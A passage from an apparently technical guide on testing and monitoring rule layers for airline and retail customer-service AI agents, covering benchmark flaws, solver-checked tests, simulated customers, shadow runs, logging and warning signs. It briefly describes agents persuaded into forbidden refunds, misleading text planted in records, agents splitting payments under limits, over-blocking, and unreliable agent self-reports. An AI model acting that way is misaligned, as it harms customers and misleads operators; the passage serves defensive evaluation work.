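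Kirgis and colleagues looked for suspicious patterns, such as tasks that nearly every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They also used two models to flag possible faults, but GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, so people still had to check each one. Human reviewers disagree too, and an earlier review by an Amazon team reached the same verdict on only 41 of the 50 tasks. Princeton's cleaned version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps 26 tasks rather than 25, and the top-ranked agent there succeeds 83.1% of the time.

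A well-designed task can still give a misleading score if the answers leak. Princeton's leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's prompt contained examples from the test. A company makes a similar mistake if it studies failed tests, repairs its guards, and then reports the new score on the same tests. It should keep some test cases hidden from the builders.

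### Using a logic solver to check the tests

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes compliance tests from a company manual and uses a logic solver to look for errors in them. A language model reads part of the manual and writes a test case with a request, the relevant facts and a list of checks on the agent's tool calls. Separately, it turns the same passage into a "world model", which defines when each tool may run and what it changes. Either the test or the world model could be wrong, so the solver, Z3, searches for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which they conflict.

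One example uses a manual for buying office hardware. An employee asks for a monitor that is in stock, so the agent should check the inventory and assign someone to fetch it, without creating a purchase order. The solver could expose two kinds of error in a test of this case:

- Suppose the checks require the first two calls but don't forbid a purchase order. The solver finds a sequence that makes both calls and then orders a second monitor. This passes every check but breaks the world model, so the test is probably too weak.
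- Suppose a check requires two inventory lookups. The solver finds a sequence with one lookup that the world model permits and that fails only this check, so the test is probably too strict.

In each case the world model might be wrong instead. A language model judges which side to correct, and the solver searches again. After five rounds, any remaining disagreements go to a person.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 cases this way from six manuals and kept 285. They read all the cases that had passed automatically and found none in which the checks and the world model shared an invented rule, although this remains possible. They removed 12 cases for other faults, such as checks that required an exact string of text. The discarded cases may have tested some of the hardest rules, so a company using this method should write tests by hand for any part of its policy that the remaining cases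 don't cover.

The finished tests also catch required tool calls that the agent never makes, which guards on tool calls can't do. When six models were tested, these omissions accounted for 76% of the failed checks.

### Manipulative customers and simulated customers

Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of how an agent handles pressure. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 valid airline tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the rules about four times as often.

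The refusal set should include customers who lie about the facts, claim that a supervisor has approved the request, or keep asking after a refusal. It should also include misleading text in records that the agent reads. The permitted set needs angry and insistent customers who do qualify, because a layer that treats insistence as a sign of fraud will turn them away. Results should count customers as well as attempts, since a customer who is refused four times may succeed on the fifth try.

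Most of these tests use a language model to simulate the customer, which tends to make the agent's job easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite much less often. Simulators also tended to give all the necessary details at once.

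Human ratings differed from the automatic score too. Participants judged 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. These ratings are useful for judging service but not compliance, because a customer who receives a forbidden refund will probably be satisfied.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated customer cannot decide to abandon its goal. A real customer may leave after one wrongful refusal, even if the agent would have corrected itself two messages later. Tests with simulated customers therefore probably understate the harm from wrongful blocks.

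Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's score on retail tasks varied by up to nine points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulated customers were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A verifier that has to recognise consent could likewise be less accurate on unfamiliar phrasing, so a company should test it on messages from its own customers.

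Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the ranking changes, the company should rely on the human results.

### Trial runs without live effect

Before enforcing a new rule, a company can run it on past conversations and list the tool calls it would have blocked. Yu and colleagues do this separately for each tool, and they found the reversed payment rule in their telecom policy this way.

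A replay can miss violations. When Sankar and colleagues replayed unguarded conversations through their formal policy, they could not check consent, so their count of 13 authorisation failures is a minimum. A replay can also make a rule look more harmful than it is. Yu and colleagues' airline rules would have blocked five of the six recorded attempts to book a flight. But in live simulations, agents changed their plans after a block, and average success rose from 39% to 48%.

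The next stage is a shadow run, in which the rule checks live conversations and records its decisions but blocks nothing. Staff compare a sample of these decisions with their own. If the agent itself is new, it can propose actions during the shadow run while staff continue to handle the cases. A shadow run doesn't show how the agent reacts to a block, so the company should turn the rule on for a small share of customers first, with staff ready to take over.

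### Versions, logs and repeat tests

Every rule needs a version number, an owner and a start date. When the layer makes a decision, it should record the rule behind it and the facts it used. For the 30-hour-old economy ticket, the log entry could look like this:

```
time:      May 15, 3:00 p.m.
call:      cancel_reservation
decision:  block
rule:      cancellation eligibility, version 7
facts:     booked May 14, 9:00 a.m.; economy; no insurance;
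           nothing flown; no flight cancelled by the airline
versions:  model 3, prompt 12, tools 5
```

If the customer complains in August, staff can see why the agent refused and whether the rule has changed since. If version 7 turns out to be wrong, they can also find everyone it affected. The layer should log allowed calls in the same way, because they may include calls that a missing rule would have blocked.

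These entries should come from the software that runs the tools, because *HANDBOOK.md* identifies the agent's own report as the least reliable part of the record. Error messages can also miss failures. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of one low-cost agent's failures on airline tasks left wrong data behind without any tool error.

A change in the policy, the model or the tools calls for new tests:

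- **Policy:** Update the prompt, guards, verifier checklists and expected test answers together, then test cases on both sides of every changed limit.
- **Model:** Repeat both full sets, with and without the rule layer. The same code guards helped GPT-5.4 and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an old result may not hold for a new model. A new reasoning setting counts as a new model here.
- **Tools:** Check that every guard still receives the fields it needs, and that each new function has rules attached.

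Tool changes are easy to overlook because they don't change the policy or the model. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 1,196 failure records from GitHub and found them concentrated in execution, tools, APIs and infrastructure. Failures in the research literature more often concerned planning and reasoning. Developers may report broken tools more often than planning or reasoning errors, but broken tools are also what a company can expect to see in daily operation.

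Teams need a standard for accepting new rules, or the rule layer will fill up with patches for single incidents. *FIRE* (2026), which derives runtime rules from failed runs, accepts a rule only if software can detect the failure, a test shows a benefit when the rule fires, and an audit finds that the rule applies to the right tasks. It then freezes the code so that later results refer to the same version.

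### Watching the layer in service

Once the layer is live, the company should track how often each rule blocks a call and how often cases go to a person. In the airline example, 10,000 requests a month produce about 29 blocks a day, and with only random variation the daily count would fall between about 18 and 39 on 19 days out of 20. An alarm set at those limits would go off every few weeks even when nothing was wrong. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. Wider limits for the daily total and a weekly check of each rule would reduce the false alarms.

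Block rates don't show which forbidden actions the layer allowed. In the example, 20 of the 9,140 allowed requests broke policy, and a random sample of 200 would have about a 36% chance of including any of them. Reviewers will find more if they concentrate on large refunds and on customers who got a "yes" after an earlier "no". Software can also search all the logs. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks complete records against them. As with near misses, a sample of its findings should be compared with human judgements before anyone relies on them.

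The following signs deserve investigation even if no customer has complained:

| Warning sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| One rule's blocks jump overnight | A tool has changed a field's name or format, or someone has released a faulty rule |
| A rule never blocks anything | Nobody has attached it to the right tool, its condition can never be true, or the model already refuses these requests |
| The agent keeps repeating a blocked call | The block message doesn't name the missing step, or the guard requires evidence it cannot receive |
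| Refusal scores rise while permitted scores fall | The layer is over-blocking |
| Results are correct but lookups become rarer | The agent is trusting customers' claims, so near misses are increasing |
| Blocks fall while transfers to staff rise | A new model or prompt has made the agent hand over cases it used to attempt |
| The agent promises actions that the guard then blocks | The prompt and the guard contain different versions of the policy |
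| Customers succeed after starting a new chat | Decisions vary between attempts, or the layer ignores earlier refusals |
| Many refunds fall just below the approval limit | Customers have learned the limit, or the agent is splitting payments |
| Every check passes, but a customer's total exceeds the limit | The layer checks each action separately, the kind of failure that *Compositional Policy Violations* describes |
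| Reviewers approve almost everything within seconds | They have too many requests, or the threshold sends them too many harmless ones |
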